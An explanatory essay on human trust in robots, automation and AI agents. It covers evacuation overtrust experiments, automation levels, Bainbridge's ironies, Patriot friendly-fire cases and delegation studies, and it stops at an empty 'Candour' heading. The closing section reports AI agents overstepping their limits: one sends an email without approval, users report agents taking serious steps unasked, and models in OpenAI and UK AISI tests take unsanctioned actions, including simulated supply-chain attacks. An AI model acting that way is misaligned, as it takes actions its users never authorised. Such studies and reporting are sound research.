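A ship's GPS receiver can only display a position, but a robot can look at people, nod while they talk and apologise. People use such cues to judge each other, and the cues are useful because they usually accompany something that matters. For example, a colleague who nods at the right moments has probably been listening. Whether the cues are as useful for judging a robot depends on what makes the robot produce them.

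Bayes' rule makes this more precise. After someone sees a cue, the odds that her partner has the quality she cares about are

new odds = old odds × (chance of the cue if the partner has the quality ÷ chance of the cue if not)

Suppose half of a speaker's colleagues pay attention to her, and that attentive colleagues nod at the right moment 80% of the time and inattentive ones 20%. A well-timed nod then raises the chance that a colleague is listening from 50% to 80%. If a robot's makers program it to nod at every pause, it nods just as often when it has not understood her, so the nod is no evidence that it has. A speaker who treats it like a colleague's nod will trust the robot too much.

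### What raises trust in robots

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2011), by Peter Hancock and colleagues, combined the results of earlier research and sorted the influences on trust into three groups. Factors related to the robot had the strongest association with trust, with an average correlation of 0.24. The average was 0.11 for factors related to the environment, such as the task and the team, and 0.09 for those related to the person. Few studies had measured the personal factors, so their low rank may partly reflect a lack of evidence.

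Among the robot factors, performance had a correlation of 0.34 with trust, compared with only 0.03 for attributes such as personality and human likeness. In experiments, attributes mattered more, but still less than performance. An update by Hancock and other colleagues, *Evolving Trust in Robots* (2021), kept the three groups but identified more factors within each that affect trust. Neither analysis covers whether the robots deserved that trust.

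People also seem to have some idea of what robots are good at. *Trust in the Danger Zone* cites earlier research in which people trusted a robot more when it judged a threat from physical evidence than when it judged one from someone's psychology.

### The mock fire

In an emergency, a robot's performance may matter less than these correlations suggest. Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech asked 42 volunteers, most of them students, to follow a robot to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. For some volunteers, it went into the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one. Once the volunteers were in the conference room, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come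 in by.

Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) quotes Robinette as saying that all the volunteers followed the robot, however badly it had performed before. His paper, *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), gives the more exact result that all 26 people in the main experiment followed it, including 13 whom it had guided badly a few minutes earlier. The other volunteers took part in smaller trials of different failures. With a sample of only 13, the true share of people who would follow a robot after seeing it err could be as low as about 80%, but the researchers had expected these people not to follow it.

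People had some reason to follow the robot, because smoke filled the way they had come in and the robot was pointing to a real exit. In a more worrying trial, the robot pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture. People questioned the robot when it made such an obvious mistake during the emergency itself, but some still followed its directions.

This robot did not look much like a person, and its main social cue was the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side, which worked rather like a uniform. A firefighter's uniform is good evidence that the wearer is a firefighter, because a fire service issues it and impostors risk punishment, but anyone can paint those words on a robot. Robinette wondered whether people would leave their babies with a robot if it had a sign saying it was for child care.

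In the group's earlier simulations, which had no realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had already made mistakes. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that danger makes people depend on a robot more, perhaps because relying on it lets them shift responsibility for the decision. This explanation is plausible, but the simulations also differed from the mock fire in other ways.

### Random advice about whom to kill

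People may follow a robot's advice even when they are in no danger themselves. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had people play a drone operator. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, half marked as enemies and half as civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to remember which kind it was. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer, which the participant could then change before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot described itself as fallible, but its advice was random. Participants did not learn during the task whether they or the robot had been right.

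In the first experiment, 135 people changed their answer in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed and 1.2% of those where it agreed. Their initial answers were right 72.1% of the time, but their accuracy after a disagreement was 53.8%. UC Merced's announcement, *Study* (2024), rounds the results to about two-thirds of people letting the robot change their minds.

Participants used some judgement in deciding when to follow the robot. If it disagreed equally often with right and wrong answers, these figures imply that people gave up about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones. They also changed their answers more often when they were unsure. Their initial confidence averaged 49 out of 100 for answers they changed and 66 for those they kept. A person who is only guessing should take advice from anyone who does better than chance. The participants' mistake was to assume,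 without evidence of its record, that this robot did.

A robot's human likeness had little effect on how much people trusted it. A life-sized robot in the room was no more persuasive than one projected on a screen. In a second experiment with virtual robots, people trusted the most humanlike version modestly more than the least humanlike one, but with every version they changed their minds most of the time when the robot disagreed with them. Perceived intelligence mattered more, since people who rated the robot as intelligent were more likely to give way.

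### Past the exit in virtual reality

Realistic mock emergencies are difficult to stage and to get approved by an ethics board. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to run them in virtual reality. Alan Wagner had also worked on the mock fire.

A large study in this line of research, led by the University of California, Merced, appeared in the journal *Computers in Human Behavior* and reached the news in December 2026. Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* (2026) reports that nearly three out of five participants followed a robot into simulated danger. According to Hong's Korean news report, *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다* (2026), about 300 students entered a virtual copy of the laboratory, accurate down to a red stapler on the desk.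 A robot then guided them around, went the wrong way twice and acknowledged its mistakes.

Some students then faced a simulated fire, with the smell of smoke from a device around their necks and hot air from a heater. Others faced a simulated shooting, with recorded screams and breaking glass. The robot announced an emergency and told them to follow it. Overall, 59% did, passing safe exits or hiding places on the way towards the flames or gunfire. A humanlike robot was followed by 69% of students, and another kind by 49%. When the robot shut down instead of giving directions, every student immediately fled or hid.

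The gap of 20 percentage points is probably real, but its size is uncertain. If about 100 students met each robot, the margin of error is about 13 points either way. The two robots may also have differed in ways unrelated to human likeness. Students who generally liked robots were more likely to follow one into danger, but neither a person's liking for robots nor a robot's face indicates how well a particular robot navigates.

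### Were they obeying the experimenter?

A student in a study of robot guides may think she is supposed to follow the robot. *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, sets out an earlier plan for the shooting scenario that was meant to prevent this. The robot would tell participants that they could go anywhere, then follow them for two minutes while they explored. It would also tell them that they could use any visible exit at any time. During the shooting, participants would see other people in the simulation escape through nearby exits.

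The shutdown result answers part of the objection, because everyone whose robot shut down went for safety. Students evidently took the danger seriously and could find somewhere to go. But a robot that has shut down gives no orders, so the result does not show whether students who followed a working robot were obeying it or the people who supplied it. The difference between the two robots is better evidence that the robot itself mattered, because both belonged to the same laboratory and obedience to the experimenters should have affected both groups equally. That obedience could still explain much of the 49%. Researchers could test this by having a loudspeaker give the same bad directions and counting how many people follow them.

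Another doubt is that people may take risks in virtual reality because nothing can hurt them. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* reports a preregistered study that repeated a physical evacuation in a matching virtual building. In both versions, a robot tried to lead people to an unfamiliar exit when familiar ones were closer. People's choice of exit, the time they took and their trust in the robot were closely similar in the two versions. This is good evidence that the headset didn't make people follow the robot, but it doesn't rule out obedience, because people in both versions were taking part in an experiment.

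People could obey robots in this way outside the laboratory too. An office worker who meets a guide robot in a real fire will probably assume that the building's managers have tested it, much as a taxi passenger assumes that someone has checked the driver. She would be trusting the managers, which would be reasonable if they had tested the robot. Holbrook and his colleagues measure overtrust by how far people follow the robot, which is reliance in the terms used here, so their measure does not distinguish her from someone who trusts the robot itself. According to UC Merced's *How I AI*, Holbrook also studies people who feel that they are no longer responsible because the robot is "in charge". Some of them may follow the robot without trusting it much.

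Holbrook recommends that designers avoid making robots too humanlike in some settings. However, Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) reports research suggesting that people may like personable AI more but are more likely to obey AI that sounds robotic. A humanlike body and a friendly manner may therefore have different effects, and making a guide robot sound more mechanical could increase obedience.

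The shutdown result suggests another safeguard. A lost guide robot could stop after telling people to use the nearest exit. This would work only if the robot could detect that it was lost. People in real buildings may also do worse on their own than the students did. Georgia Tech Research Institute notes that people often stay put when an alarm sounds or pass a nearby exit to reach a familiar entrance.

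### When an expressive robot makes mistakes

Errors damaged trust more in a calm conversation than in the mock fire. *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior in social human-robot interaction* (Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues, 2026) reports how people reacted to Pepper, a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. Fifty men took part, according to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*. For half of them, Pepper made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said "uh-huh". For the rest, it said the same things but did not move.

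Each man chose the most useful item for surviving on a desert island and ranked five paintings, and the robot Pepper then tried to change his mind. Pepper behaved sensibly in two sessions, but in a third it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks and defended its choices with illogical arguments. Its influence on the men's decisions fell by more than half, and their trust dropped sharply whether or not the robot was expressive.

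Krueger says that a charming robot loses more by making a mistake than a plain one does. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that errors reduce trust. *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026) reports that errors reduced trust and influence with both the expressive and the plain robot, and that expressiveness changed how people's brains responded to the errors. With the expressive robot, activity rose in two brain regions that people use to track broken expectations and infer intentions. Closer coordination between these regions predicted higher levels of the hormone oxytocin, which predicted lower trust and less influence. The researchers found these links in exploratory analyses, with about 25 young men in each group and one model of robot.

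If the pattern holds up, the expressive robot's gestures led people to treat a malfunction as bad manners. That makes sense when judging a person, because someone who interrupts and argues illogically may not care what others think. But Pepper was following a script, so its rudeness was not evidence of any attitude toward others.

Errors halved Pepper's influence, yet half of the people in the mock fire followed a robot they had just seen go wrong. The reason for this difference is unclear. Time pressure may explain it, or it may matter that Pepper was still making mistakes when it gave its advice, whereas the guide robot had made its mistakes earlier. The second explanation would fit the dark room trial, where people became doubtful only when the robot was obviously wrong at that moment.

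### Apologies, denials and explanations

Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot made an error and responded with a humanlike face and voice. People found it more trustworthy than a neutral version that made no error. The proposed explanation is that a robot that notices its mistakes seems aware of what is going on. If so, admitting its wrong turns may have helped the robot in the UC Merced study keep people following it, even though the wrong turns were part of the experiment and admitting them didn't show that the robot could detect a real mistake.

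Regaining trust after a mistake also depends on timing. In *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (2015), Robinette, Ayanna Howard and Wagner tested 319 people in a simulated office evacuation. An apology or a promise to do better did not restore trust immediately after the robot's mistake, but could do so when the robot next asked people to follow it. The robot was equally reliable in both cases, so the difference cannot have come from people judging its abilities more accurately.

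Denial seems to be a poor way for a robot to repair trust. In *"I Don't Believe You"* (2019), an experiment with 82 people, Sarah Sebo and colleagues had a robot break a promise to its opponent in a competitive game. Players were most likely to retaliate when the robot seemed to have broken the promise on purpose and then denied it. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert compared apologies, denials, explanations and promises from a robot co-worker that kept making mistakes. Denials worked worst, and none of the four fully restored people's view of the robot's trustworthiness, which seems right, since the robot was still making mistakes.

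Bayes' rule shows why a robot's apology should usually count for less than a person's. Suppose half of the people who let a colleague down will do better next time, and that 80% of these apologise, compared with 40% of the rest. An apology then raises the chance of improvement from 50% to 67%. It is informative because apologising is unpleasant and creates an expectation of change, which deters some people who don't intend to change. Developers can easily make a robot apologise after every error. Its apology then leaves the chance of improvement at 50%, because it would apologise whether or not it was going to improve.

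As with the missed visa application, only the company could back the apology with a real sacrifice, for example by withdrawing that model of robot until engineers had found the fault.

An explanation that takes little effort to give can still be useful if it is true. If a guide robot explains that its map of the third floor is out of date, people know to ignore it there and can still follow it elsewhere, which improves the resolution of their trust. *Robots are enforcing rules. How they treat people matters* (University of Michigan School of Information, 2026) reports that clear explanations and consistent enforcement increase trust in robots with authority over people. But a false explanation could be just as clear, and people escaping a fire have no time to check it.

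Some explanations should reduce trust. *Red or blue door* points out that people may increasingly lose trust in robots because of conflicting priorities as well as errors. Suppose a guide robot leaves an injured man behind because its makers designed it to save the largest group. If it truthfully tells him why, he should trust it less the next time he is on his own, however sincerely it seems to apologise.

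## What changes when automation becomes autonomy

A guide robot that leaves an injured man behind to save a larger group puts one goal ahead of another, which an autopilot holding a set altitude never has to do. The problems people have with simple automation remain when a machine works out its own course of action, and several become harder to solve.

### Where the line falls

Whether a machine is automated or autonomous depends on who chose its steps and whether anyone listed the conditions it would encounter, not on how long it runs without a person.

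A thermostat that runs for years without attention is still automation, because its designers decided everything it does. When the room is too cold, it turns the heating on. An autopilot holding altitude is also automation. It reacts to gusts that nobody predicted individually, but engineers wrote the equations that turn each deviation into a movement of the controls, and they specified the speeds and turbulence in which those equations work.

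Lane keeping is harder to classify, though it is probably best described as automation with a learned part. Its action is fixed, which is to steer the car back towards the middle of the lane. But it usually finds the lane with software trained on images, and no engineer listed every combination of worn paint, shadow and rain, so its users face some of the problems of autonomy. A driverless taxi is autonomous in both respects, although the passenger sets the destination and the company decides where the car may go.

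The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, defines autonomy more broadly in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), as a capability that makes an action automatic or, within programmed boundaries, "self-governing". That would include the thermostat. Five years later, the research organisation CNA (2017) still considered the word's meaning unsettled. The narrower definition is more useful for studying trust because it depends on how much a user can know in advance.

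### Ladders of automation

Engineers have often preferred a scale to a single line. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles, proposed ten levels. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, set them out roughly as follows:

1. The person does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
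3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

This scale measures who makes the final decision, which is different from autonomy in the sense used here. A simple thermostat belongs near the top, though it has nothing to choose. A system that devises an ingenious plan and then waits for approval is at level 5.

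Parasuraman and colleagues also divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Each stage can be automated to a different level. A navigation system locates the car and calculates a route without help, but leaves the steering to the driver.

For cars, the engineering body SAE International uses six levels:

| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
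|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or intervenes for a moment | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road throughout |
| 3 | Drives in certain conditions | Takes over when the car asks |
| 4 | Drives in certain conditions and can stop safely by itself | Nothing, in those conditions |
| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Nothing |

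These levels describe how the driver and the car divide the driving, so a car's level may not match its capability. Tesla's Full Self-Driving can navigate across a city but is level 2, because the driver has to supervise it. A slow shuttle on a fixed route around a campus could be level 4.

The Defense Science Board reviewed many military studies of such levels and advised the Pentagon to stop using the levels. It objected that they lead designers to focus on the computer rather than on how it and the operator work together. They also imply that a vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission, when it may be flying itself between waypoints while a person controls its camera. The Board wanted designers to ask instead which decisions belong to the computer and which to people at each rank of command, how this changes during the mission, and what is lost with each gain. For example, a system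 tuned to give the best results in familiar situations may become brittle and fail badly in unfamiliar ones.

Some industries reached a similar view from experience. Jamieson and Skraaning recount in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that several airlines trained pilots with a strict hierarchy of levels, then dropped it because pilots can combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in ways that don't fit a single hierarchy. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. Jamieson and Skraaning add that the SAE scale leaves out emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, which also control the car.

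The SAE levels have nevertheless survived, probably because police, insurers and courts need to know who was supposed to be watching the road, and a short list of roles gives them a starting point. The levels are little help to a passenger deciding how far to trust the car.

### What the trustor has to judge

Someone who uses automation can usually learn what it does from a list. A driver knows that cruise control holds a speed, and she can try it on an empty road. Nobody can write such a list for a driverless taxi. If street scenes varied in only 20 yes-or-no respects, such as whether it is raining or a cyclist is on the left, there would be more than a million possible scenes. After 50 smooth rides, a passenger has met a tiny fraction of them and has to guess how similar the rest are. She will also struggle to trust the car for some functions and not for others, because she can't tell where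 one function ends and the next begins.

An autonomous taxi decides how to reach a destination as well as driving there. When a passenger asks to go to the station, the software decides whether to take a shortcut past a school or stop in a cycle lane. She may be pleased to arrive on time and still object to how the car did it. Punctual arrivals are poor evidence that the car's methods are acceptable, especially when any harm falls on other people. Baier's example of a babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple raises the same problem, but parents and babysitters, unlike passengers and software, share many unspoken rules about what the job includes.

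Much of the taxi's behaviour also comes from training, so an engineer may have no written rule to look up for how it passes a delivery van. The company can also revise the software overnight. Suppose a driver has learned that her partly automated car brakes late for cyclists. After an update, she may be guarding against a fault that has gone while missing a new one. Most updates presumably make a car better on average, but she can't tell from that which particular situations it now handles differently.

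Lee and See list performance, process and purpose as bases for trust, and purpose may be the hardest of these to judge in an autonomous system. The purpose of an altitude hold is obvious from its name. A self-driving taxi has to balance the passenger's time against her comfort and the safety of people outside, and the company's engineers or the training data determine how much each counts. Two cars could have identical records on ordinary days and show a difference only when these goals conflict, such as in how small a gap they accept in front of a cyclist when running late.

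The Defense Science Board offered some reassurance by pointing out that an autonomous system's software contains designed limits on what the computer may decide. This applies best to limits that engineers add separately, such as a map of the streets a taxi may use. A passenger can reasonably trust the car to stay on those streets more than they trust any particular choice it makes there.

Operators may also react to uncertainty by trusting too little. The Board listed operators' lack of trust among the barriers to using autonomy, and found that the armed forces were neglecting functions that already worked well, such as automated take-off and landing. In a later study, the Defense Science Board called for work on trust and trustworthiness together. That seems right, because people trained to trust a brittle system would go from using it too little to relying on it too much.

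### The ironies of automation

When designers cannot list every situation, they usually keep a person in reserve for the ones they missed. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why this person is likely to fail, using examples mostly from industrial plants.

Her argument starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and tries to remove them. But the designer's own mistakes also cause trouble. The designer also leaves the operator with the tasks nobody knew how to automate, which may be an odd mix of the most difficult ones.

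One of these tasks is to take over when the automation fails. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. This skill fades without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching a controller may handle the process like a beginner. She also takes over only when something is wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

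The operator's knowledge fades as well. People remember best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

Even an operator with perfect skill and knowledge needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over in seconds can't do this and must act on very little information.

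Asking an operator to watch closely all the time is unlikely to work. Experiments on vigilance found that even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where almost nothing happens. An alarm can alert her to problems, but somebody then has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers can make her keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. The officers of the Royal Majesty plotted the ship's position every hour, and it still ran aground.

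The most serious irony is that the operator must monitor a computer that was installed because it makes some decisions better or faster than she does. She cannot check each decision as it happens, so she can only judge whether the results look acceptable. A good controller may hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Bainbridge called this monitoring an impossible task and concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human help, may require the most spending on training.

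Bainbridge reasoned mainly from what psychologists knew about skill and memory, and gave few measurements of how much harm these effects do. But the argument probably applies more strongly to an autonomous system. A person who takes over from an altitude hold needs to know the state of the aircraft, while someone who takes over from a system that plans also needs to know the system's goal and what it has already done to reach it.

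Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, framed the problem as one of situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes an "automation conundrum" in which, as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, its operators know less about the situation and are less likely to be able to take over. Endsley's slides, *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, attribute this to weaker monitoring, poorer feedback from the system and the difference between doing a task and watching it.

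Endsley's claim is about takeovers, and a more reliable system could still be safer overall. Suppose a partly automated car makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles and its driver fails to catch one error in 100. She can expect a crash every 100,000 miles. If engineers reduce the errors to one every 10,000 miles but she becomes less alert and misses one in 20, she can expect a crash every 200,000 miles. The improvement makes her less safe only if she misses more than one in ten. Whether greater reliability makes drivers safer therefore depends on how fast their attention declines as errors become rarer, which researchers have to measure.

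### Does more automation make failures worse?

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments comparing different degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it had a higher level at some stage or covered later stages, then ranked the conditions in each experiment by people's results. More automation went with better performance when the automation worked (an average rank correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1) and worse performance when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34). Wickens named this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Situation awareness also tended to fall as automation increased.

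The damage seemed greatest when automation went from analysing information to selecting actions. In the experiments that included this change, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. This fits the idea that people stay aware of a situation by choosing actions themselves, but only two of those experiments had tested people after a breakdown, and both came from the same research group. The idea is worth testing in design work, but the evidence is too weak to base a rule on.

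Jamieson and Skraaning objected that most of the 18 experiments had used students doing laboratory tasks they had just learned. Only four had other participants, and these provided little support for the effect. Jamieson and Skraaning then reported their own experiment in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. More automation did not worsen the crews' performance during failures or change their workload in the way the model predicted, and their situation awareness improved.

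Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the automation in this experiment had not failed. A valve in the plant had stuck, but the computerised procedures that helped the crews kept working, and one would expect a working aid to help people deal with the fault. The awareness test asked operators which measurements were important, and they could know that a valve's position mattered without knowing whether the valve was open. The experiment included only eight crews and did not measure routine performance. Operators also reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation.

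The reply shows that the nuclear experiment cannot refute the effect, but evidence that experts suffer from it is still missing. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for complex work. Experts may do better because they practise for emergencies and know the plant well. If so, the kind of training Bainbridge recommended would explain why the trade-off is hard to find among them, and the laboratory results may apply better to car drivers, who get almost no training in supervising automation, than to nuclear operators.

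### The Patriot shootings

Even expert crews can fail when they have little time and only the machine's own information. The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and can fire missiles at them with or without an operator's approval. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The Defense Science Board mentions friendly-fire deaths as an example of the new kinds of failure that come with more autonomous equipment.

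On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the British board of inquiry, the classification rules covered such missiles worldwide, which was too broad for the threat in Iraq. The aircraft did not respond to the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

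The board found that the crew had followed their rules and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. It also thought the computer would probably have changed its classification if they had waited. The crew could have refused to fire, but most of what they knew about the target came from the computer they would have been overruling.

Ten days later another unit shot down a US Navy Hornet and killed its pilot. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes how an officer ordered the launchers made ready in response to what looked like an incoming ballistic missile. The system was in automatic firing mode, so it launched. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the humans had moved from approving each shot to having to prevent it, apparently without realising what their order would do.

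A Pentagon task force reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in the campaign, while Iraq had made only nine ballistic missile attacks. A system that mistook one sortie in 4,000 for a missile would have raised more false alarms than there were real attacks. Designers had built Patriot for heavy missile attacks, in which trusting the computer would have made more sense.

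Patriot was automation by the definition used here, because it applied rules that engineers had fixed beforehand. Those rules were badly suited to some conditions in which the system was used, and the crews had no quick way to find that out. With a learned system, the crews might not even have had rules to examine afterwards.

### Handing back the wheel

Drivers face a similar problem with less training. A level 3 car signals the driver to take over when it reaches its limits, and researchers have timed the response, mostly in simulators. In 2019, Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 85 metres in that time.

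Designers have to allow for slow drivers, so the average time to resume control is a poor guide. In a 2017 simulator experiment by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency. The slowest would have covered about 800 metres in that time. Drivers respond faster to urgent requests, but a driver who grabs the wheel quickly may not yet understand the traffic. In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to steer stably, as one would expect from Bainbridge's account of the operator's missing "feel".

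At level 2 there may be no request at all, because the driver is supposed to notice the problem herself. Results have conflicted on how well drivers keep watching, so Vasta and Biondi (2025) undertook a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*. Some earlier experiments had found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the system was on, but others had not. Some had also found an unhelpful change in mental workload, while others had found it about the same as in manual driving.

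Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer*, which draws on a September 2026 New York Times report, relays experts' warnings that drivers grow complacent as the technology improves. Guy Mangiamele, whose company tests new car technology, expects Tesla's system to make a mistake after perhaps 500 or 1,000 miles. Someone who drives 30 miles a day would then see an error every two to five weeks, which is often enough to be dangerous but leaves many uneventful journeys in between.

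Kyle Shanahan, an American football coach who had used Tesla's system for years, bent down to pick up his phone, wrongly believing that the system was on, and his car veered into oncoming traffic. A more reliable system could not have prevented this crash, but a clearer signal of whether it was on might have. Shanahan took full responsibility. Carscoops says that the driver alone is liable at level 2, but the jury in the Key Largo case evidently disagreed.

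Some people rely on these systems because they drive badly without them. Carolyn McBride, a 72-year-old Tesla owner who has trouble seeing at night, credits her car with preventing her from hitting a pedestrian. She may well be safer with the system than without it. But the system depends on the driver as a backup, and she would be less able than most drivers to take over in the dark, when she relies on the car most.

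A car at level 4 doesn't need the driver as a backup, because it can pull over by itself. Bainbridge gave much the same advice for industrial plants, recommending automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. For a driverless taxi, this works only if the software detects conditions it can't handle and the car has somewhere safe to stop. If it stops on a level crossing, someone still has to move it.

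## Delegating work to AI agents

A chatbot's wrong answer does no harm until somebody acts on it. An AI agent can send emails, spend money and delete files in its user's name, so it may have acted on a mistake before she sees it. The user is granting it authority as well as accepting its advice. Take the woman who asked an agent to submit her visa application. She needs to judge three things about it:

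- Competence: will it do the task, for example by filling in the form correctly?
- Scope: will it do only what she would authorise, or might it also pay for a faster service she doesn't want?
- Candour: will it report what went wrong, such as a photograph that failed to upload?

Competence is close to what Mayer and colleagues call ability, while scope and candour are closer to integrity. An agent can be good at one and bad at another, so excellent work is weak evidence that it will admit to a failure.

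### Competence

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals half an hour and an AI agent to complete a task that a large American company had used in hiring data scientists. The task was to build a model that predicted which employees would leave, but the data did not record who had left, so the participants had to invent a stand-in for it.

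The task contained a trap, because an agent given the whole brief at once would build the stand-in from the same measurements it then used to make predictions. Suppose it counts everyone who works long hours and attends few meetings as a leaver, then predicts leavers from their hours and meetings. The model will look extremely accurate, but no one can use it to tell who will really leave. Of the 15 participants who produced a model, 11 had this error in theirs, and none of the 11 noticed it.

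People who left more of the decisions to the agent tended to finish more of the task but understand the work less. The rank correlation between a person's involvement and the completeness of the work was −0.59, while the correlation between involvement and understanding was 0.73. One designer sent the agent only two prompts, one with the full brief and one asking whether the result met the requirements. He handed in complete work but could not explain how any of it had been made.

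Ma and colleagues also conclude that people who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid solutions, but their evidence for this is weaker. Participants who understood their work well scored 62% for validity and the others 51%, a gap that could easily be due to chance in such a small group. Expertise didn't help much either, since four of the six experts who built a model made the circular error, as did seven of the nine novices. The time limit probably made it harder to both finish the task and understand the work, because job applicants had originally had several days.

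People who trusted AI more at the start were more confident in their results at the end (a correlation of 0.68), but graders did not rate those results any higher. Seven of the 12 novices were also less involved in supervising the AI than they had said they would be.

### Scope

In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), Pochampally, An and Chen asked 20 computer science students to complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. The students rated each task from 1 to 5.

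| Task | Success | Trust | Wish to approve first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan two days | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students complained that the agent had sent the email without checking with them, although sending it was part of the task. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning that the user is unhappy because the agent went further than she would have authorised, even if it did the work well. One student admitted telling the agent to send the email but still thought it should have waited for a person to review it. Users' instructions evidently leave out some of the limits they expect an agent to respect.

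An email to a professor is visible to someone else and can't be taken back. A mistake in checking the assignment could have done a student more harm, but the agent only identified a file, which the student could look at before submitting anything. Pochampally and colleagues therefore suggest that irreversible, visible actions reduce trust more than high stakes do. They warn that the two tasks also differ in other ways. For example, the email had the lowest rating for success, which may explain part of the drop in trust.

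Complaints from users show how agents exceed their authority, but not how often. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 descriptions of agents failing in delegated work. In 15.7% of these, the agent misjudged the limits of its authority, usually by doing work outside the task or taking a serious step without asking. Agents that asked for permission unnecessarily accounted for only 1.2%. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 unverified reports from other sites and classes 43.4% as overeagerness and 3.4% as severe. Neither collection counts the tasks that went well. Mittal and colleagues also asked 73 experienced users which failures they had met, and the answers were unrelated to how common each failure was on Reddit.

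Tests can measure how often agents exceed their limits, but the results depend heavily on the test. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks, without the safeguards it uses in its products, and recorded whether they went beyond the permitted targets. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and the newer GPT-6 Astra in none. But in the simulated security tests in the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned actions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Users therefore can't assume that an agent that respected its limits in one setting will respect them in another.

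### Candour

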